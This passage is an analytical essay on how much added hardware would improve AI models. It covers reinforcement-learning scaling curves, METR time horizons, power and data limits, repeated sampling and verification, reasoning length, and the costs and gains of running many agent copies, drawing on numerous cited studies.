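The returns follow a different curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to compare training methods, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. Every 100 training steps, they gave the model 1,000 mathematics problems that they had kept out of its training, with 16 attempts at each. The success rate, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

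R = R0 + (Rmax − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^k)

R0 is the success rate at the start, and Rmax is the ceiling. Cmid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. If k is 1, ten times Cmid gives 91 percent of the possible gain, and a hundred times gives 99 percent. A 200-fold increase could therefore greatly improve a model that had received little reinforcement learning but barely improve one near its ceiling.

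The ceiling depends on the method, so more hardware doesn't remove the need for better methods. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's final layer more precisely, the ceiling rose from 52 to 61 percent. A larger model also had a substantially higher ceiling. Other changes mainly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones.

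The curve may not be S-shaped. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted this formula and a simpler one, in which every tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount to the score. Both matched the data almost perfectly, because most training runs end long before a ceiling would become visible. Both also gave reliable predictions for mathematics runs with up to twice the computation, but were less accurate for programming and planning. At 200 times the computation, the two formulas could give completely different predictions, and the paper's experiments are too small to show which is right.

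Reinforcement learning also has a serial part, because the model has to write its answers before it can learn from them. Khatri and colleagues' longest run on the 8-billion-parameter model took 7,400 steps, with answers of up to about 14,000 tokens. At 100 tokens a second, a full-length answer takes more than two minutes, so 7,400 of them in a row would take 12 days. The team let the model write new answers while up to eight updates were still under way, which could reduce this to a day or two if hardware were unlimited. An owner could therefore improve an existing model much sooner than train a successor, provided the existing model was still well below its performance ceiling.

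### The length of task a model can complete

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has a measure that is easier to interpret than prediction error. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it is predicted to have a 50 percent chance of completing. A model with a ten-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a task that takes people ten hours.

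Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a rate that multiplies it by 3.3 in a year. In METR's latest results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which multiplies the horizon by ten in a year. They also report horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

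The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. However, a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always make tasks harder by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly harder for AI than tasks taking two. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of task length, so this flaw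 affects the older part of the trend more than the recent part.

A larger doubt is whether the results apply to ordinary work, because software can check most of METR's tasks and companies can use reinforcement learning to train models for them. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although the best models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

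In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google about work inside the companies. For tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, the forecast lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figures and 41 times Google's. This is a serious objection to reading a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do 27 hours of any office work, but a weaker objection to using METR's measure to compare models.

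### How much of the trend is due to hardware

Longer horizons came with larger training runs, but also with better algorithms, better data and more spending on research, so the trend alone cannot show how much hardware contributed.

Epoch AI found in 2024 that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, or two doublings. On METR's older trend, horizons doubled 1.7 times a year. If the added computation caused all of that growth, each doubling of computation gave 0.86 doublings of the horizon, which is the most that hardware could have contributed.

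Some of the improvement certainly came from better algorithms. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given level of error about every eight months. That is equivalent to another 1.5 doublings of computation a year. If horizons depend on computation and algorithms combined, each doubling of actual computation gave only about 0.49 doublings of the horizon.

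| Assumption | Horizon with 10 times the computation | With 200 times |
|---|---|---|
| Computation gets all the credit | 7 times longer | 94 times longer |
| Computation shares it with better algorithms | 3 times longer | 13 times longer |

Ho and colleagues gave a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, which would put the last figure between 8 and 24. Improvements in data would lower it further. However, the contributions of algorithms and computation are hard to separate, because some algorithms help more in larger models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues concluded in 2025 that much of the gain credited to algorithms came from such methods, including the transformer, the design behind current language models. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress might then have been impossible without more hardware. A developer with 200 times the computation might also find methods that nobody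 could have tested before.

Hardware explains the recent acceleration less well. Horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to run AI models has grown about 3.4-fold. Some of the difference is probably because companies shifted computation into reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75 percent as much computation for reinforcement learning as for its earlier training, according to Khatri and colleagues, and OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning computation more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. Companies could raise such a small share very quickly, but once reinforcement learning takes up much of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does.

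AI models also help to develop their successors. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much this had sped up progress at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

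*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) offers a partly different explanation. It attributes some of the acceleration to AI progress having become easier, particularly through reinforcement learning, rather than to more research effort. The less AI labour contributed to the acceleration, the more productive the remaining work must have been. A larger supply of processors is not the main cause in either explanation.

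### Diminishing returns on an exponential trend

The same record shows both steep diminishing returns and steady, large gains. Each fixed improvement in error or test scores takes several times as much computation as the last. Soon after GPT-4's release in 2023, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who signed as Brian quoted an estimate that a model with 10 trillion parameters would cost about $30 billion to train, compared with $300 million for a model with one trillion. Ten times the parameters also need ten times the data, so the cost rises a hundredfold. Brian expected AI progress to slow down and gave AGI less than a 5 percent chance of arriving by 2043.

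METR's trend has since accelerated, because developers kept multiplying the computation they used and improving their methods. If each doubling of computation multiplies the horizon by the same factor, and computation doubles at regular intervals, then horizons grow exponentially too. A forecaster who expects the spending to continue can reasonably predict large gains every year, even though each extra chip adds less than the one before.

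Recent experience is also a reason not to expect too much from a single large training run. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, observed that several companies had by then trained models with far more computation than GPT-4 and had greatly expanded reinforcement learning. Horizons grew perhaps 50 percent faster than before, but without very large jumps.

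For the hardware argument, the readings differ in how much time the extra hardware would save. At fourfold growth a year, training runs take 3.8 years to become 200 times larger. An owner who suddenly had 200 times the hardware would get almost four years of growth in computation at once, but without the better algorithms and data that four years of research would normally bring. That could be a great deal of progress, but it would happen only once, since another 200-fold increase would require 40,000 times the original hardware.

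### Power, chips and data

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a single training run could be by 2030 if developers were willing to pay for it.

| Limit | Largest run (operations) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Delays within each training step | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 150,000 to 5 million |

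Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be possible, and that power would be the first obstacle to going further. A run of that size would need about 6 gigawatts, compared with 27 megawatts for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI expected power needs to grow more slowly than computation because chips would be more efficient, number formats simpler and runs longer.

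Chip production has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's forecast allowed for a single training run on the equivalent of 100 million H100s by 2030. The whole world had the equivalent of about 20 million in May 2026, and would pass 100 million in about 16 months if the stock grew 3.4-fold a year. Factories may not be able to keep up that pace, since memory was already scarce in 2026. Power may limit growth sooner. At the 1,700 watts that Epoch AI allows for each H100 and its supporting equipment, 20 million would need 34 gigawatts, though newer chips need less for the same work. In 2024, Epoch AI expected AI data centres in the United States to have about 30 gigawatts by 2030.

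Data could run short sooner than the table suggests. The indexed web contains about 500 trillion words, or 670 trillion tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run with 200 times the computation of Llama 3 would need 14 times Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, or about 210 trillion. The web might supply that, if enough of the text were good. Another 200-fold increase in computation would require 3,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's upper estimates therefore include images, video and repeated use of the same text. Epoch AI also thought text written by AI models could add much more.

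If hardware keeps growing but the training data do not, the model-size term in the Chinchilla formula shrinks towards zero while the data term stays the same, like the serial part in Amdahl's law. An infinitely large model trained on the same text as Chinchilla would still have about half of Chinchilla's reducible error. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem because the model produces its own practice answers, but somebody has to supply the problems and a way to check the answers.

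These limits apply to growth over several years. In the short run, even if OpenAI took over every AI chip in the world, it would have less than 12 times its 2025 computing capacity. Based on the two estimates of how much computation contributes, a successor trained with 12 times as much computation could complete tasks about three to eight times as long.

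## Longer thought and repeated attempts

The owner of a finished language model can also use extra hardware to put more computation into each problem. The model can reason for longer before it answers, which takes more time or faster chips because it writes one token after another. Alternatively, many copies can attempt the same problem separately, and the owner keeps one of their answers. The attempts can run at once, so they need only more chips.

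### What repeated attempts add

The software picks each token partly at random, so a model that fails a problem once may solve it on another attempt. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a single attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent in 100 independent attempts and 99 percent in 500. An owner with Alexander's 200-fold increase in hardware could make 200 attempts in about the time of one, raising the chance from 1 percent to 87 percent. But if a single attempt has a 0.01 percent chance, 200 attempts raise it to only 2 percent.

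In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let language models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in software projects, one DeepSeek model's coverage rose from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with a single attempt. In competitive programming, a small Google model's coverage rose from 0.02 percent with one attempt to 7.1 percent with 10,000, but no model in the Pythia family solved any problem in 10,000 attempts.

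If every fault in SWE-bench Lite had been equally hard, with a 15.9 percent chance of success per attempt, 25 attempts would have fixed about 99 percent of them. Scores on real sets of problems rise more slowly because the early attempts solve the easy problems and leave the hard ones. A hypothetical test might have equal numbers of four kinds of problem, which the model solves on 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 percent of attempts. The model would solve 19 percent of the test with ten attempts per problem, 43 percent with 100, and 68 percent with 1,000. Each further gain of about 25 points takes ten times as many attempts, even though the chance of failure on any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

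*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the shape of the measured curves to a long tail of problems that the model almost never solves at the first attempt. When a set has such a tail, success over the whole set follows a slow power law. One model in the study had no such tail, and its results did not follow the power law.

### Choosing the right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved even if nobody can tell which of the 10,000 answers is correct. Identifying the correct answer is no obstacle for formal proofs, which a computer can check, and often a small one for programs, which the owner can test. For most other questions, the owner needs another way to choose.

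The simplest way to combine repeated attempts is majority voting. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time. The right answer will sometimes win a vote among five attempts by luck, but the wrong answer will almost always win a vote among thousands. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the accuracy of voting approaches a limit that depends only on how often the model gives each answer. Additional votes identify the model's most frequent answer more reliably, whether or not that answer is correct.

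The gap between producing a correct answer and picking it out can be very large. Brown and colleagues gave competition mathematics problems to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9 percent with 100 attempts to 98.4 percent with 10,000. When they chose answers by voting or with models trained to score them, the largest gain in the share answered correctly was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

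A good scoring model can do better than voting. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length. On AIME, a mathematics exam for talented American high school students, o1 averaged 74 percent with one attempt, 83 percent with a vote among 64 attempts and 93 percent when a scoring model chose from 1,000. On the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a version of o1 with 50 submissions per problem scored 213 points when software chose which programs to submit and 156 when they were chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, no selection was needed because the contest's own tests identified the correct programs, and the model scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

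Three months later, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for most people, tested an early version of OpenAI's next model, o3. At OpenAI's direction, they ran it at two levels of computation. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the model solved 75.7 percent of one set of puzzles with six attempts each and 87.5 percent with 1,024 attempts, nearly halving the number of failures. The higher level took 172 times as much computation, close to Alexander's factor of 200. The average attempt was about 56,000 tokens long in both cases, so practically all the extra computation went into more attempts. The time per puzzle rose from 1.3 minutes to 13.8, so the attempts probably didn't all run at once.

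*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines what happens when automatic checks, such as tests and AI judges, sometimes pass wrong answers. Suppose a model is right 1 percent of the time, and a check passes every right answer but also 1 percent of the wrong ones. If the owner keeps running the model until an answer passes, that answer will be right only about half the time, however much hardware is available. If the model is right 0.1 percent of the time, the accepted answer will be right about 9 percent of the time, so harder problems need more reliable checks.

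*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding AI judges to a panel can make it more likely to accept a wrong answer if the judges share the same blind spots. It also reports that wrong answers from stronger models pass a fixed check more often, so a check that was good enough for one model may be too weak for its successor.

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing among the same answers. Five inexpensive models each wrote three programs for each of 100 programming problems. The team then chose one of the three programs for each of the 500 combinations of model and problem.

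| Method | Correct, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| A single attempt | 419 |
| Three attempts, the model picks one | 376 |
| The same, but keep the first program if the model fails to pick | 437 |
| Three attempts, keep the program that passes most of the published examples | 453 |

Letting the model choose among its own attempts did worse than making a single attempt, mainly because the model often returned no usable choice. Fixing that fault made its judgment somewhat useful, but running the programs on the examples worked better and took less compute.

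Repeated attempts also work only if a failed attempt does no harm. An agent that has changed a customer's account can't start again from the same position. On tasks of this kind, Yang and colleagues could let the models draft several plans but carry out only one. The results are weak evidence about the value of planning, because some models usually failed to complete the procedure.

### Scores against reasoning length

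OpenAI reported in 2024 that the accuracy of its o1 model rose smoothly with the logarithm of its thinking time. Toby Ord has estimated how much of the improvement in such models comes from longer reasoning and how much from the reinforcement learning that makes longer reasoning useful. In one comparison on hard mathematics problems, the training raised accuracy by 6 percentage points at a given length of reasoning. It also enabled the model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long, which added another 28 points.

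*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared serial and parallel methods on 456 difficult programming problems. In the serial method, the model wrote a program, looked for errors and revised it, for up to 16 rounds. In the parallel method, it wrote several programs independently and chose the one that scored best on its own checks.

| Method | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
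|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60,000 | 34% |
| Parallel attempts | 160,000 | 45% |
| Serial revision | 160,000 | 49% |
| Serial revision, where gains level off | 500,000 | 55% |
| 16 series of revisions in parallel | 7.6 million | 61% |

Serial revision did better for the same number of tokens because each new program could correct the faults of the last. But returns fell quickly. The first 100,000 extra tokens added 15 points, and the last 7 million added six. The model's ability to recognise correct programs was the main limit on the parallel method. In a separate test with eight attempts per problem, it chose a correct program for 48 percent of the problems, although at least one of the eight was correct for 54 percent.

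The broadest measurements come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far larger budgets than usual. The models could submit an answer, continue working and submit another. When a model filled most of its working memory, software replaced the older text with a summary. The table compares the average score at the largest budget other evaluators typically use with the score at AISI's limit.

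| Test | Tokens per task | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software faults) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

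The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The budgets also include everything a model reads, so only part of a 10-million-token budget goes to reasoning. A run counted as successful if any of its submissions was correct, so part of the gain comes from repeated attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when it did not.

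Extra tokens help more on cybersecurity tasks. AISI gave models isolated hacking exercises and estimated their time horizons at an 80 percent success rate. *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models' horizon rose about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to about 14, when the token budget rose twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million. In AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off.

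Some of this increase may come from having enough tokens to finish. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more computation on the same task from taking on larger tasks, which would also take a person longer. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task and billions on a week's work. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Removing the limit is useful to the owner, but it doesn't mean the model has become better at hard problems that need only a short solution.

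Even in cybersecurity, steady progress requires exponentially growing token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. As the budget grew, the number of tokens used per success first fell, because more runs reached a solution. It later rose because the extra tokens went to runs in which the model had already made a fatal mistake.

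### When more thought stops helping

More reasoning can also make answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed questions to provoke this. In one set, the model read that someone had an apple and an orange, then read some irrelevant statistics, and had to say how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but was right only 85 to 90 percent of the time when it reasoned at length. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was 70 percent for its shortest answers and 30 percent for its longest. The DeepSeek comparison doesn't prove that length caused the errors, since a model may write more when it is already confused. In the Claude experiment, however, the researchers set the amount of reasoning. Accuracy did not decline in this way on standard arithmetic tests.

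Forcing a model to keep reasoning also has mixed effects. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a method in which software inserts the word "Wait" whenever the model tries to stop. Accuracy rises at first, but then the model begins to repeat itself and accuracy falls.

In ordinary work, the usual problem with extra reasoning is that it achieves nothing. FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* compared low and high reasoning settings on more than 150 web research tasks. At the higher setting, GPT-5's score fell from 49.6 to 48.1 percent and Gemini 3 Flash's from 49.9 to 47.9, while Claude 4.6 Opus improved from 53.1 to 55.0 percent but took almost three times as long. Differences this small could be due to chance. FutureSearch attributes the lack of improvement to web research depending more on finding information than on reasoning about it.

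An owner can avoid most of the harm by testing different lengths of thought and using the best one. The levelling-off is harder to avoid, because beyond some point neither faster chips nor more of them will improve the result.

### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth the length. If success in any of the ten counts, splitting the budget raised the average score on all five tests, from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 62.5 to 65.3 percent on FrontierMath. On FrontierMath, the ten short runs did better only when the total budget was at least 9 million tokens, because with less, each run was too short to make progress.

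Newer models gained less from splitting their work into short runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, even though the comparison favoured the short runs by assuming that someone could pick out a correct answer. With so few problems and models, this is only weak evidence of a trend. If the trend continues, speed will become more valuable relative to the number of parallel runs, because only faster hardware can make a long run finish sooner.

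### Exchanging speed for ability

Speed is useful here because most work has a deadline. In an hour, a model that writes 50 tokens a second can produce 180,000 tokens, and one that writes 1,000 a second can produce 3.6 million. If the score rises by b points for each doubling of tokens, a model that runs s times faster gains

b × log2(s)

points in the same time. Twenty times the speed is 4.3 doublings, worth about 15 points at the FrontierMath rate and practically nothing at the HealthBench rate. At AISI's rate for hacking exercises, it would let the model complete tasks seven times as long before the deadline.

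These are best cases, because they assume the model spends the whole hour writing. On the GDPval tasks, writing up to 14 times as fast made GPT-5.6 Sol only 5.6 times as fast overall, which is 2.5 doublings instead of 3.8.

The exchange is also less favourable for current models than it would be for a person. METR (2026) compares how the scores of agents and people rise with the time or money they spend on a task. On most tasks, agents do better on small budgets and people on large ones, because the agents' scores level off sooner. A current model given 200 times as long would probably gain much less than Alexander's fast Einstein, who gets as much from two hundred years of thought as a person would. This could change as models improve.

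Longer reasoning can partly replace a better-trained model. In one comparison of reading tests in MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, models needed about ten times as many tokens to match others trained with ten times as much computation. This is similar to Jones's result for the board game Hex, where the factor was about fifteen. But each model had a limit beyond which more tokens did not help. Using the better model may also be cheaper. On mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 77 to 87 percent with three attempts and a judging stage, at 18 cents per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 95 percent correctly in one attempt, at 10 cents per problem.

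There is little evidence about very hard problems, which are the most interesting case for the hardware argument. After an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, OpenAI measured how often its models could solve the problem with different amounts of computation. This is the right kind of experiment, but OpenAI chose the problem because a model had already solved it, so we can't infer from the result how many other famous problems models would solve by thinking longer.

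### Does speed become intelligence?

When Xiaomi announced its fast version of MiMo-V2.5-Pro, it wrote that "speed itself begins to transmute into intelligence". It reasoned that the model could try dozens of lines of thought in the time one used to take, then check and correct them.

Independent attempts don't need a fast model, because they can run at the same time. The fast service was about ten times as fast as the ordinary one, so one fast copy could make ten attempts in the time an ordinary copy takes to make one. Ten ordinary copies running at once could do the same, and at Xiaomi's prices they would cost a third as much. Ten attempts raise a 10 percent chance of success to 65 percent, but a 1 percent chance to just under 10 percent, and only if there is a way to recognise the right answer.

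Xiaomi's claim is stronger where each attempt corrects the one before, because running more copies can't shorten that process. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, serial revision raised the share of problems solved from 34 to 55 percent but used about eight times as many tokens as a single attempt. A model running ten times faster could complete the whole series in the time an ordinary model needs for one attempt, so it would look like a much more capable programmer to someone waiting for the answer. Running it even faster would deliver the same 55 percent sooner, since further rounds of revision added almost nothing.

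## Many copies instead of one fast mind

Tomasik expects that fifty times the hardware would give 50 human-level AIs instead of one, and doubts that this would be very important. The value of the 50 copies depends on the work. They can finish 50 unrelated jobs, such as separate legal cases, in the time one copy needs for one. But to finish a single large job sooner, they have to divide it and put some of their effort into coordination.

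### What dividing the work costs

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The new people have to learn the project, their colleagues have to stop and teach them, and everyone has more people to keep informed. A group of n workers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten workers, 1,225 for 50 and about 50 million for 10,000. With managers, most pairs don't need to talk to each other, but the work may then have to wait for a manager.

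Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for Brooks's effect in groups of 1 to 32 AI agents that built web applications. Tokens per agent fell as groups grew to about eight members, then rose. This only hints at growing overhead, because token counts don't measure how good the applications were or how soon they were ready.

A new copy of an AI has all the skills of the original, so it needs no general training. But it doesn't know what the other copies have done on the project, and somebody has to tell it. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, describe the possible loss with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything one agent has read and worked out, and M a message based on C. Then

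I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A copy that receives only the message can't know more about the answer than a single agent that makes perfect use of C. Real models overlook things in long texts, however, so a good summary can sometimes be more useful to them than the full material.

Dividing a job is harder when its parts depend on each other. If two copies write two connected files at the same time, each has to guess how the other's file will work. In *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026), Claude Code's agent teams were the fastest existing method on one set of projects, but their code passed the fewest tests. A method that grouped files by their dependencies took 45 to 52 percent less time than writing them in sequence, and its code passed more tests. When almost every file depends on almost every other, this method puts them all in one group and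 the work becomes serial again.

The copies must then merge their results. *CooperBench* (2026) compares pairs of coding agents with single agents given the same total work, on more than 650 tasks chosen because their two halves were likely to conflict. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), the best agents lost nearly half their capability when they worked in pairs, and letting them exchange messages made almost no difference. In one case, an agent warned its partner that a planned change would conflict with its own work. The partner acknowledged the warning and made the change anyway. Copies should do better on projects whose parts are less likely to conflict.

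Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. By a standard statistical formula, if the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, averaging the answers of N copies is only as good as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.1, ten copies count as about five and 10,000 copies as just under ten. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a more flexible formula for the number of agents that contribute independent evidence. Depending on one of its two parameters, that number either keeps growing with the size of the group or reaches a hard ceiling.

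### When 10,000 copies count as 100

Economists combine all these losses in a single exponent. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) gives a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of technology, I is the research effort (such as the number of researchers) and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The exponent λ describes how much additional effort speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, researchers partly duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way, and N equally good researchers count as only N^λ researchers.

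| Copies | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.2 | 7 | 23 |
| 200 | 2.9 | 14 | 69 |
| 10,000 | 6.3 | 100 | about 1,600 |

Tomasik suspects that AI research could go at least ten times faster with 10 to 50 times the funding. If a tenfold speed-up took 50 times the funding, λ would be about 0.6.

Most estimates come from comparing research effort with patents or productivity across companies, countries or years. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier results that range from 0.10 to 0.85. Most of that range comes from a 2000 study of developed countries by Michael Porter and Scott Stern, which gave values from 0.20 to 0.85, depending on the method. Across the full range, 10,000 copies could count as anywhere from fewer than three to about 2,500.

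Better data of the same kind might not settle the matter. When research effort and technology both grow steadily, economists can infer only the ratio λ/β from their growth rates. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year and technology by 2 percent. These rates fit both a λ of 1 with a β of 2 and a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1. But if research effort suddenly grew 10,000-fold, progress would at first become 10,000 times faster if λ were 1 and 100 times faster if λ were 0.5. To estimate the two exponents separately, economists need sudden changes in research effort that were unrelated to how promising the research looked, and such changes are rare.

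Estimates of λ based on people may also be wrong for copies. λ could be higher for copies because each is as able as the first, whereas a field that doubles its staff often has to hire less able people. It could also be lower, because people differ in training and ideas while copies share the same blind spots.

Jones's formula describes a whole field, in which thousands of researchers work in small groups, mostly on separate questions, and read each other's results. The owner of 10,000 copies could organise them the same way. In a single large team, extra members can reduce total output, which is impossible in the formula.

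### One agent against several on equal budgets

The fairest way to test dividing the work is to give one agent as much computation as a whole team. Tran and Kiela did this with five kinds of team and four models from 2025, on questions that require several facts in sequence. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning per question, single agents answered 41.8 percent correctly on average, and the teams answered between 33.3 and 38.8 percent. With 10,000 tokens, the best teams caught up (42.3 percent, against 42.6 for single agents), mainly because the single agents had stopped improving. With only 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the best kind of team did better than single agents (37.0 percent against 29.0). With larger budgets, a team did clearly better only when the researchers damaged the text, for example by replacing 70 percent of it with random words.

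Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested teams of up to four agents on a wider range of work. They gave single agents more rounds of reasoning to make up for the lack of teammates. The last column of the table shows how the score changed with the worst and the best of four team designs.

| Task | Score of one agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
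| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Computer administration | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Software faults | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 57% | −70% to −39% |

Using a team of agents instead of one changed performance by an average of −0.3 percent. Teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens to reach the same performance as one agent. In financial analysis, different agents could study company filings, news and operations separately. In the *Minecraft* tasks, one agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and make the object in three steps. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory.

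Teams rarely helped where a single agent already scored above about 45 percent. In the journal version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues treat this threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal law. Part of the effect is arithmetic, since a score of 60 percent can't improve by 80 percent without exceeding 100 percent. Better models will also take on harder tasks, where their scores will start low again.

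### What larger teams have achieved

Someone with spare hardware doesn't have to keep to an equal computing budget, and may welcome any improvement from extra copies. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that divides a question among several other agents. A team led by Claude Opus 4, with the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as workers, scored 90.2 percent higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's own research test. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team divided the list and succeeded, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

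Such teams of agents use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents use about four times as many. Much of the gain may therefore come from the extra computation. In a separate web search test, the number of tokens alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Running searches in parallel also cut research time by up to 90 percent on complex questions. Early versions sometimes launched 50 agents for a simple question, or had several agents run the same searches. Anthropic thought most programming tasks were less suitable because they have fewer independent parts.

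Later tests on programming support this. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compares agents that built whole programs alone with agents that had up to 20 helpers. On randomly chosen tasks, the helpers raised the share of tests passed by 1 to 5 percentage points and made the work 2.6 to 3.8 times as expensive. At equal spending, the single agent did at least as well as the agent with helpers.

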